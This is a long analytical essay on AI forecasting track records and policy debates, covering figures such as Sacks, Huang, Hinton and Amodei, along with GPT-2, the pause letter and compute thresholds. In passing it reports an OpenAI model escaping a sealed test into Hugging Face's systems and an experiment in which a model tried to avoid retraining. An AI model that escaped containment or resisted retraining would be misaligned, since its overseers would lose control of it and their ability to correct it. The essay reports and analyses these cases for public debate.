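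A disappointing model should still have lowered some people's estimates of the chance that AGI is near. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 30% chance of AGI within three years (odds of 3 to 7), and that a launch like GPT-5's was twice as likely if AGI was further off than that. The odds would then fall to 3 to 14, or about 18%. These numbers are only illustrative, but to bring 30% down to 1%, the launch would have to be more than forty times as likely if AGI was further off, and nothing about GPT-5 was that informative.

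The slowdown that many people inferred from the launch did not happen. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The launch was a bad guide to the following year, though these results don't show that AGI is about to arrive.

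### The advisers' interests and the policies at stake

Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, until November 2024. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile from a group that tracks corporate influence on government, reports that Sacks recruited him and that the firm's two founders each gave $2.5 million to a political committee supporting Trump in 2024. In government, Krishnan helped draft the AI Action Plan and an executive order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws.

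Krishnan also defended the sale of American AI chips abroad, including to China. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he describes the race as a contest to have most of the world use American chips, models and applications. Selling chips widely is a sensible way to win customers if AGI is decades away, but if it might be a few years away, the same chips could help a rival build it first. In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI made that policy easier to defend, although the administration had favoured chip exports before GPT-5 came out. He was still unhappy with forecasters the following winter, when a creator of AI 2027 moved its dates back, as Gary Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*.

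Sacks was a venture capitalist who kept ties to his firm, Craft Ventures, while he advised the president. Lichtenberg notes that the firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and in Elon Musk's company xAI when Sacks took the job. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had hundreds of investments in companies with some connection to AI. He denied any conflict of interest.

Sacks mainly targeted state law. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that he warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that a "fit of pessimism" and 1,200 different state laws could make America lose its lead over China. Like Thierer's testimony, this answers one undated warning with another. Sacks had already blamed public distrust on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*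 (Roytburg, 2025) reports both this accusation and a denial from Open Philanthropy.

Campaign groups with industry money have mostly relied on arguments that don't depend on past forecasts having failed. The largest, Leading the Future, spends on elections and began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It campaigns for a single national policy and says that differing state rules would lead to job losses and help China.

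### Jensen Huang's zero

In an interview excerpt that CBS released on 18 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that he also called concerns about AI safety legitimate and wanted companies to assign more engineers to it. But he rejected the "doomsday narratives" of other AI executives and questioned their motives.

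Five days later Huang appeared on Ezra Klein's podcast, where Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang replied, "Enough predictions" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He said the number had no basis in research and that such talk was harmful because it might frighten young people out of going to college. He said of the people who make these predictions, "Their track record is literally horrible."

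Huang was right that nobody has calculated Hinton's figure from data. Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess". But a probability of zero is also a prediction, and a much more confident one. Under the ordinary rules of probability, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at exactly zero. Reaching 2031 will also do little to show that Huang judged better than someone who put the chance at 2%.

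Huang's earlier remarks were more cautious. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that when Trump phoned Huang onstage at the All-In Summit to call AI fears a hoax, Huang did not repeat the word. Dina adds that Huang also said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. The headline dates these remarks to August, but the summit was in mid-September, so he probably made the 0% statement days later. The statements also conflict less than Dina suggests, because a company could lose control of a system without ending the world, and Huang told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can "but not faster than we should".

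Nvidia supplies the chips that most leading AI companies depend on, and Hong describes it as the most valuable company in the world. Huang is one of its largest shareholders. A slowdown in AI development would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, and tighter export controls would cut it off from some customers. Amodei was then calling for a slower pace and independent safety evaluators, and Altman had begun to make similar arguments. Huang wanted governments to hold companies to existing law before writing new rules. He claimed that the executives asking for regulation really wanted relief from the laws that already applied to them.

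In the remarks that Scribner quotes, Huang gave no examples of the horrible record. In March 2024 he made a forecast of his own, that AI would pass any test people take within about five years, or by about 2029. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores both hits and misses, had settled five of its twelve forecasts by August 2026 and counted four as failures. Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman each made one of the four, and all of them have also warned that AI could be catastrophic, so the list partly supports Huang. But the failures, like most of those in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, were promises about what AI would do, not predictions of disaster.

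### What happened to the radiologists

Hinton's entry on that list is the example sceptics most often use against him. Huang did not raise it in the exchange that Scribner reports, but on other occasions he has cited the growing number of radiologists to argue that AI creates jobs. At a conference in Toronto, Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, whom he compared to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He called his five-year forecast "completely obvious", then added that it might take ten years. Critics usually leave out the ten-year figure, but that deadline has also passed.

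Demand for radiologists grew. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology, 4% more than the year before, according to the magazine *Works in Progress*. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, and hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies. The Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to more than 400, the *New York Times* reported.

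The software did improve. By 2017 a Stanford program could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a small panel of radiologists, and American regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Most of these do one narrow task, and many perform worse on scans from hospitals that didn't supply their training data. Reading images also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's working time. The rest includes advising other doctors, talking to patients and supervising scans. Hinton told the *Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

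That defence is only partly convincing, because Hinton's advice was about whether to train people for the whole job. Medical schools that followed it would have made today's shortage worse. The episode is a good reason to discount his judgement of how fast a profession will change, especially when he calls something obvious, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

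### The White House after Mythos

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on safety testing. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Then in spring 2026 Anthropic gave about fifty companies a preview of Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House objected when Anthropic proposed to extend access to 120 companies. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* called this "sort of" the start of federal regulation of AI releases.

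Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that within weeks officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, an idea they had mocked when Biden's officials proposed it. Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models. The National Security Agency used Mythos to search for flaws in Microsoft's products, even though the administration was in court defending its designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". By then, Sacks had left his post for a place on the president's council of science advisers.

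By early summer the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of Mythos and OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. 凤凰网科技 reports that the government cited national security.

Mythos was dangerous because of what people might do with it, a risk that Sacks had hardly addressed in his post. These events therefore did not prove the forecasts of a runaway superintelligence right, but they did show that the clustering of models offered little reassurance once one of them had an ability that officials feared. Officials acted because they could see what the model was able to do, without waiting for the "actual harms" that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues had asked for.

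The change had limits. In his July interview with the *Financial Times*, shortly after he left the government, Krishnan promised that "there will not be an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. He said that an office that made companies hire "a team of lawyers" before releasing a model would never happen under Trump, PYMNTS reports. In September Trump rejected calls for more regulation and said existing criminal and civil law could deal with the problem. He also announced an "AI Force" and a new AI czar, but gave no name or date for either. By October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was criticizing alarm without solutions while telling AI companies to take responsibility for their risks. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said the United States would propose a system with China for warning each other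 of AI incidents.

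## Critics who see missed dates as evidence of industry hype

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan used missed forecasts to argue against new rules for AI companies, but other critics cite many of the same misses to argue for stricter ones. They say predictions of imminent AGI, including the frightening ones, have helped the industry raise money and influence politicians. They want regulators to deal with the harm AI already does and the power a few companies hold. Their arguments reached a large audience in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic.

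### Jacob Coxon's warning and Gary Marcus's reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread had 169 million views within five days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

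Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the claims companies make for language models, responded two days later in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against people who had called him an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. He thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people at the two companies believe, and right to accuse the companies of hubris. In another post, which Talking Points Memo quotes in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he called Coxon's account of the thinking inside the laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)", though he thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon.

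Marcus argued that these people know little outside their technical work. He said anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how a hostile, superintelligent machine would manage to kill everyone, and he had never seen anyone do this with sophistication. The best attempt he knew was the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He praised it as a call to take AI risk seriously but found its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. He also accepted that superintelligent machines will presumably exist one day. This part of his case doesn't depend on companies having missed their forecast dates.

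He also argued that a decade of "Doomer" talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because each time someone announces that AI will kill everyone, "VCs toss in billions more". He wrote that the people behind the warnings have received perhaps close to a billion dollars without demonstrating a solution to the problem they describe. But he gave no figures linking the warnings to investment, and venture capitalists had other reasons to invest, such as the companies' fast-growing sales.

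### Dario Amodei on who writes the code

Company forecasts are these critics' best evidence, because executives made them in public and some had short deadlines. Amodei described a world in which AI writes 90 percent of the code at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 10 March 2025, and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes "essentially all of the code". The first statement was a capability forecast due by 10 September 2025, but the second could hardly fail because it stated only a possibility.

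The forecast failed outright if it is read as a claim about all software. After the six months, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, citing surveys in which AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that went into use. In January, Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at 20 to 40% for most businesses outside Anthropic.

Amodei defended the forecast by narrowing it. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its partners. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it held for many teams but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from Redwood Research, a group that works on the risk of AI escaping human control, examined this narrower claim. It estimated that AI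 wrote about half the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared code, and 90% only on a minority of teams. Including scripts that are run once and thrown away would bring the share closer to 90%.

On the narrow reading, the forecast was late. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, had written no code by hand for more than two months, but he was only one engineer. *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* (The Executive Brief) reported the company's own figure, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its products in May 2026. That was fourteen months after the forecast, at the company where it was most likely to come true first.

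Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was more generous, concluding that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that AI may well have written 90% of the lines of code produced on the forecast's anniversary. The blogger had marked the date in his calendar, expecting to find the forecast laughable. He had no measurements, and Fortune's figures from two months earlier suggest a lower share. Still, a sceptic who had expected AI's share to stay small would have been further off than Amodei.

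Redwood's author was troubled less by the missed date than by Amodei's failure to admit it. Anthropic gains when progress looks fast, but it also asks the public to trust what it says about danger. The author shares the critics' suspicion of company forecasts but not their view of the risk, since he put the chance of AI systems taking over the world within ten years at about 20%. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That may be a fair summary of his longer forecasts, but a margin of a year or two would cover almost any miss on a forecast of three to six months.

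### Elon Musk's moving date

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) treats this as the old prediction with a new date, and compares it to a decade of overoptimistic forecasts about driverless cars. He offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply.

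The 2024 guess failed on any ordinary reading, since people still did many everyday jobs better than the best models at the end of 2025. But Musk didn't define "smarter", and by then AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a defender could choose a definition that makes the guess correct. His new forecast is more demanding and easier to judge, because a single digital task that AI can't do at a superhuman level at the end of 2027 would refute it.

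Marcus observes that Musk's errors always favor his share price, and he blames journalists for repeating the predictions without checking earlier ones. The direction of the errors is weaker evidence of salesmanship than it seems, because a sincere optimist would err the same way. Herbert Simon, who had nothing to sell, made the same kind of error in 1960. Repeating the mistake without mentioning the earlier one is more suspicious, and both Musk and Amodei did that to some degree.

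### A company timeline in Brussels

In a speech on the European Union's budget on 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence and learned, after a lengthy process, that the Commission had relied on statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

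In November 2025 more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the sentence, RTÉ reported. In their letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, they called the three executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The signatories also feared that she was encouraging a speculative bubble, according to The National (2025). A week later the letter had over 200 signatures. Two of the people behind it, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), wrote that the same speculation had entered the Commission's main plan for AI, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to "unlock a leap" in capabilities.

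The scientists were right to object to the sources. A government that wants to know when a technology will arrive shouldn't rely so heavily on people who profit from the belief that it will arrive soon. Huang's presence on the list is also awkward for him, because sixteen months after the speech he called other forecasters' record "horrible".

The letter's claim that the statement was "inaccurate" was weaker, since the year in question hadn't begun. Whether von der Leyen was right depends on what "approach" means. By November 2026 public models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, which comes close to human reasoning in one field but proves little about others. She drew a modest practical conclusion, that the next budget would have to respond quickly to changes nobody could foresee, which is sensible even if the date is wrong.

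### How AGI displaces other arguments

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, has given the fullest account of how such timelines are used in politics. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine that can solve nearly any problem is about to arrive, the resources needed to build it seem small, and other ways of solving those problems seem like a waste of effort. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's energy use by saying that people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change anyway, so AGI offers the best chance of solving it. The institute points out that promoters of AGI don't have to show how it would solve a problem, as promoters of earlier technical fixes did.

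These critics argue that a date that keeps moving is useful to the industry, because investors keep paying for chips and data centres as long as AGI seems near. The vagueness of the term also helps. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

AI Now supports its doubts with a precedent and a survey. In the 1980s the Reagan administration, worried about Japan, spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative that failed by its own standards. The institute sees the same reliance on ever more computing power today. The comparison is a good warning about governments that fear a rival, but it is weaker as a forecast, because extra computing power has produced large gains over the past decade. In the survey, 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Their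 opinion concerns only one method, and companies were already adding others.

The institute applies its argument to warnings about AI as well as promises. It holds that people who talk about extinction make flawed products seem all-powerful, strengthen the case for an arms race with China, and reduce the debate to whether AI should be developed faster or slower. In its view, this leaves little say for nurses who know how AI affects patients, or parents who object to facial recognition in schools.

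In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the same charge by comparing the AI industry to the tobacco industry. From 1953, American cigarette companies fought regulation by demanding more research into harms that scientists had already found. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives draw attention to future harms to make present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, seem minor. He points out that executives including Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and then did not pause. That September, von der Leyen repeated the industry's language about extinction, praised voluntary rules in the United States moments later, and within months was pressing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

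Musk's conduct fits this account, since he founded xAI in the same year he signed the pause letter. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, and a pause would have hurt them most. The final AI Act also contains extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's 2021 draft, so fear of future AI did lead to some new rules in Europe. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned the strategy together, and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked.

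The science writer Philip Ball is more concerned with who gets the blame. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) discusses an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a sealed test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. News reports described the model as "going rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. He adds that the operators could have stopped it at any time if they had been paying attention. This is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but it is less reassuring than Ball suggests, because people who fear losing control of AI expect operators to be careless or distracted at the wrong moment.

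According to the article's subheading, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Ball gives no count to support this. His main example is a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. That forecast isn't due yet.

### Is talk of doom a form of marketing?

People who call the warnings marketing may mean that the warnings help the companies, or that the speakers don't believe them. There is reasonable evidence that confident forecasts help the companies. In the talk where he made his prediction about code, Amodei was asked what could stop AI's progress. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, one of his answers was that "a kind of belief" that the technology will not move forward could make the stock market fall, leaving companies short of capital and making the belief come true. An executive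 who thinks this has a strong motive to keep investors hopeful. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, thinks that predictions of apocalypse also help the industry attract investment. That claim is less secure, because a warning that a product could kill its customers advertises the product's power but also invites lawsuits and regulation, and none of these critics has measured which effect is larger.

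The evidence that many employees mean what they say is much better. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares in it would have become his, so he had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of gambling with people's lives. Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) draws on several months of conversations with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and describes them as "increasingly spooked". Fortune reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. The warnings are also older than the companies,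 as I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge published theirs decades before OpenAI was founded.

The companies' actions are harder to interpret. Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon, but paddo reports that the plan he then released has Anthropic continue developing AI. Marcus had already asked such people, "why are you working on this at all?" in an interview carried by CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). They usually answer that someone less careful would otherwise develop advanced AI first. That belief suits an AI company's interests, but its leaders may still hold it sincerely.

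The calm tone of the warnings adds to the suspicion. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) accepts that safety researchers are sincere. But he argues that most people would be frantic if they saw a serious chance of human extinction next year, so they distrust someone who reports that chance as a percentage in a measured post.

Marcus and Ball both think the insiders are sincere, so the accusation of deliberate deceit has little support even among the industry's better-known critics. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues instead that Silicon Valley spent years promoting a myth of geniuses who build machines beyond ordinary understanding, and now seems to believe the myth itself. This may well be true of some people, but applying it to all of them would be unfair, because any sign of sincerity would then count as further proof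 of delusion. Sincere people can also be wrong, and Hubinger's sincerity doesn't make his 10% figure any better founded.

### The same failures, opposite policies

These critics can sound much like the opponents of regulation. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, lists failed predictions much as Ronald Bailey did in *Reason*. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. Jones calls warnings about AI "criti-hype", criticism so exaggerated that it promotes the product. Nirit Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors call a similar idea "AI Panic Marketing". Both the critics of hype and the opponents of regulation tell governments to concentrate on actual harms.

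They want governments to do very different things about those harms. Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter, though not the later statement on extinction, and told the Senate that May that AI needed a national or international agency. TerraDaily reports that Altman, sitting beside him, backed the idea. Ball wants urgent legislation on fraud, deepfakes, child abuse images and copyright infringement. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter* (2025) urged von der Leyen to stand by Europe's digital laws while the US was threatening sanctions over those laws. Marc Andreessen and Adam Thierer would oppose most of this.

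The two groups also disagree about how fear of AI affects regulation. Andreessen thinks it leads to too much regulation, which large companies then use to shut out small ones. Kayser-Bril thinks politicians regulate real companies too little because they are worrying about imaginary machines. If Kayser-Bril were right in every case, officials who dismiss the fear should be more willing to act on present harms. But in 2025 the Trump administration both mocked predictions of doom and attacked state AI laws, many of which deal with ordinary harms.

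Amodei rejected the idea that one concern must displace the other. When a questioner at the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that human misuse was a bigger danger than the machines themselves, he replied that "we shouldn't say this risk is distraction from that risk", because people will have to deal with them all. He dismissed this problem too quickly, since politicians have limited time. But some rules would address both concerns. A law requiring companies to secure their test systems and report every escape would have made OpenAI answer for the Hugging Face incident, as Ball wants, and would also have helped people who fear that a later model might do something much worse.

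## Defenders who say the warnings were never refuted

Opponents of regulation and critics of hype both tend to count the warnings of catastrophe among AI's failed predictions. Defenders of the warnings reply that most of the failed predictions were promises, and that almost nobody predicted AI would kill everyone in a year that has already passed. I. J. Good's warning about control had no date. Jacob Coxon spoke of the end of this decade, and Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers the years to 2036. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected machines smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043.

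A warning whose date has passed may still have been reasonable, because it makes sense to warn of a terrible event even if it probably won't happen. Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, gives an example on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing a flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one wolf attack, so a shepherd should raise the alarm whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. Someone who correctly gives each of ten unrelated dangers a 5% chance has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them happen. Grace therefore wants people to score the whole track record of a person or movement instead of denouncing each warning that doesn't come true.

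Her calculation leaves out the chance that people stop responding after many false alarms. It also works as a defense only for those who said the danger was unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are close to certain that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, so they could not use it if someone built such a system and no catastrophe followed.

### A search for failed predictions

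In January 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss AI risk, examined the charge that AI safety advocates were crying wolf, or giving false alarms that lead people to ignore a later true one. She found that critics were making two separate accusations.

One claim about technology in general came from the venture capitalist Sarah Guo, who had said at a *New York Times* conference the month before that people once thought everything from trains to electricity was the end of the world. The writer looked for these fears and could not find them. Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, but the writer found nobody who expected trains to destroy humanity. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, and one of them sued to stop it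 in 2008. Physicists had checked and agreed that it was safe. In all the writer's cases, either the experts were largely unconcerned or hardly anyone feared anything as large as the end of the world, but many leading experts are worried about AI.

That difference matters, but she looked only at technologies. Experts such as Paul Ehrlich and S. Dillon Ripley were badly wrong about other catastrophes. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that the record of past doomsayers is a valid argument, though a weak one. In a passage he contributed, Will Petillo lists four warnings that had wide expert support. He counts overpopulation as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people have so far averted or reduced. Petillo worked from memory and admits that his judgements are subjective. Counting an averted disaster as a correct warning is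 fair for the ozone layer, because scientists had measured the damage. Without such measurements, a movement could excuse any failed prophecy by saying that the disaster had been averted.

The other accusation is that AI safety advocates raised specific false alarms. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said at the same conference that people were discounting the warnings because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". The writer collected five published versions of this accusation, including one of Roose's, and none cited a failed prediction. She then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had proved false. No reply met her standard. People sent her proposals to regulate small models, complaints that Yudkowsky refuses to give dates, and the story of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019.

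She acknowledged that fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, that most of her followers share her views, and that her standard was high. She also pointed out that nobody could prove such predictions don't exist without checking everything AI safety advocates have ever said. Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction about the end of the human era comes close to what she was looking for. Her search is reasonable evidence that such predictions are rare, but not that there are none.

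In the comments on her essay, a researcher complained that a popular Twitter account often came close to crying wolf. His team had run an experiment in which an AI model tried to avoid retraining, and he thought the account's post about it implied that the model had tried to escape in real use. Other readers disagreed about how misleading the post was. A person can exaggerate a danger without making a forecast, so a search for failed predictions would miss cases like this.

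### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019). Critics often say that the company called the model this, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts the phrase in quotation marks. OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), because of "concerns about malicious applications". It released a much smaller version instead.

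The announcement lists four malicious uses that the company could "imagine":

- misleading news articles;
- impersonating people online;
- automated abuse or fakery on social media;
- automated spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money.

None of these harms is a catastrophe, and none was predicted for a specific date. The company called its decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure" the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019. The Decoder reports that the feared harms had not occurred by then, probably in part because similar models were already available.

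Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, judged it more harshly than many defenders do. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that everything on the list did happen, but mostly years later, with much better systems, and with less effect than he had expected. People filling the internet with low-grade text to make money was the most disruptive use, and the company had not listed it. He thinks people like him have "a poor record" of judging the timing, scale and severity of harms. He also suspects that holding the model back provoked others to copy it. By his estimate, training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later, so no one could have controlled the technology for long.

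OpenAI's tentative warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm about how soon and how badly people would misuse language models, not a failed prediction of catastrophe. OpenAI was right about the longer term when it wrote in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish".

Anthropic limited access to Mythos in spring 2026 and released a version with safeguards about two months later. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus called this the same routine as in 2019: "Scare, hype, release." He noted that Dario Amodei and Clark had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, and that Anthropic's valuation rose after the scare.

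The evidence for danger was much better the second time. According to The Decoder, Mythos produced 181 working attacks in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two from Anthropic's previous model. Mythos also found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years. Anthropic had said from the start that it would release such models widely once it had safeguards, so the release does not show that the warning was false. Marcus remarked that "the world has not ended," but Anthropic had not claimed that Mythos would end it.

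### What the pause letter asked for

The March 2023 open letter gave no date or probability for a disaster, though sceptics often treat it as a prediction that models beyond GPT-4 would be catastrophic. Its best-known lines are four questions about whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate away all jobs, develop minds that might replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". *Using AI to cheat* (Coyne, 2023) quotes all four. The signatories did assert that AI systems able to rival human intelligence can pose serious threats to society, and that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race".

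The rest consists of recommendations. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories wanted the six-month pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. Mila, an institute founded by one of the leading signatories, notes in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) that the letter "stops short of saying all AI development is dangerous".

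Still, people don't usually demand an immediate halt to something they think is safe for now. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* answered, "That point is now." Companies trained much stronger models without pausing, and no catastrophe followed. That counts somewhat against the letter's urgency, and more against any signatory who thought disaster was likely within a year or two. It counts very little against someone who put the risk at about 1% or wanted time to prepare for later models.

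### Rules for models that proved harmless

The best examples of false alarms in the Twitter replies were proposals to regulate models above a set amount of computing power. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed strict rules for general-purpose models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers would have had to undergo outside audits, maintain strong security, and stop developing or withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". One person replied that the group had defined such models as able to pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned, meaning if their goals differed badly from what people intended.

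Models above the lower limit were already in wide use. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of word fragments in its training text, and then by six. Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download months before the proposal came out, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion fragments. That gives about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the limit. The essay concedes that the limit was a mistake and made advocates look alarmist, but argues that a proposed rule is not a prediction, because people sensibly regulate things that will probably turn out fine. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point with a joke about a critic who sees no wolves and complains that posting a boy to watch for them is "crying wolf".

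This defence works better for registration or audits, which cost little and can be worthwhile even when the risk is very low. A duty to withdraw any model that isn't provably trustworthy makes sense only if the risk is substantial. Llama 2 and similar models have caused no disasters, which suggests that The Future Society set the threshold far too low.

The campaign group StopAI reportedly went further. It claimed on its website that every model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP risked a sudden takeoff and human extinction, and demanded that developers delete all such models, but later removed the statement. The essay's author could not confirm the report but was not surprised by it, and called it the most straightforward case of crying wolf she had found. She asked critics not to judge the whole movement by its fringe. That is reasonable, as long as defenders don't judge all sceptics by Jensen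 Huang's "0% chance" claim.

### Can the warning ever fail?

The defence that few warnings have failed is weaker if few could have failed yet. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate most work, and they begin by noting that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

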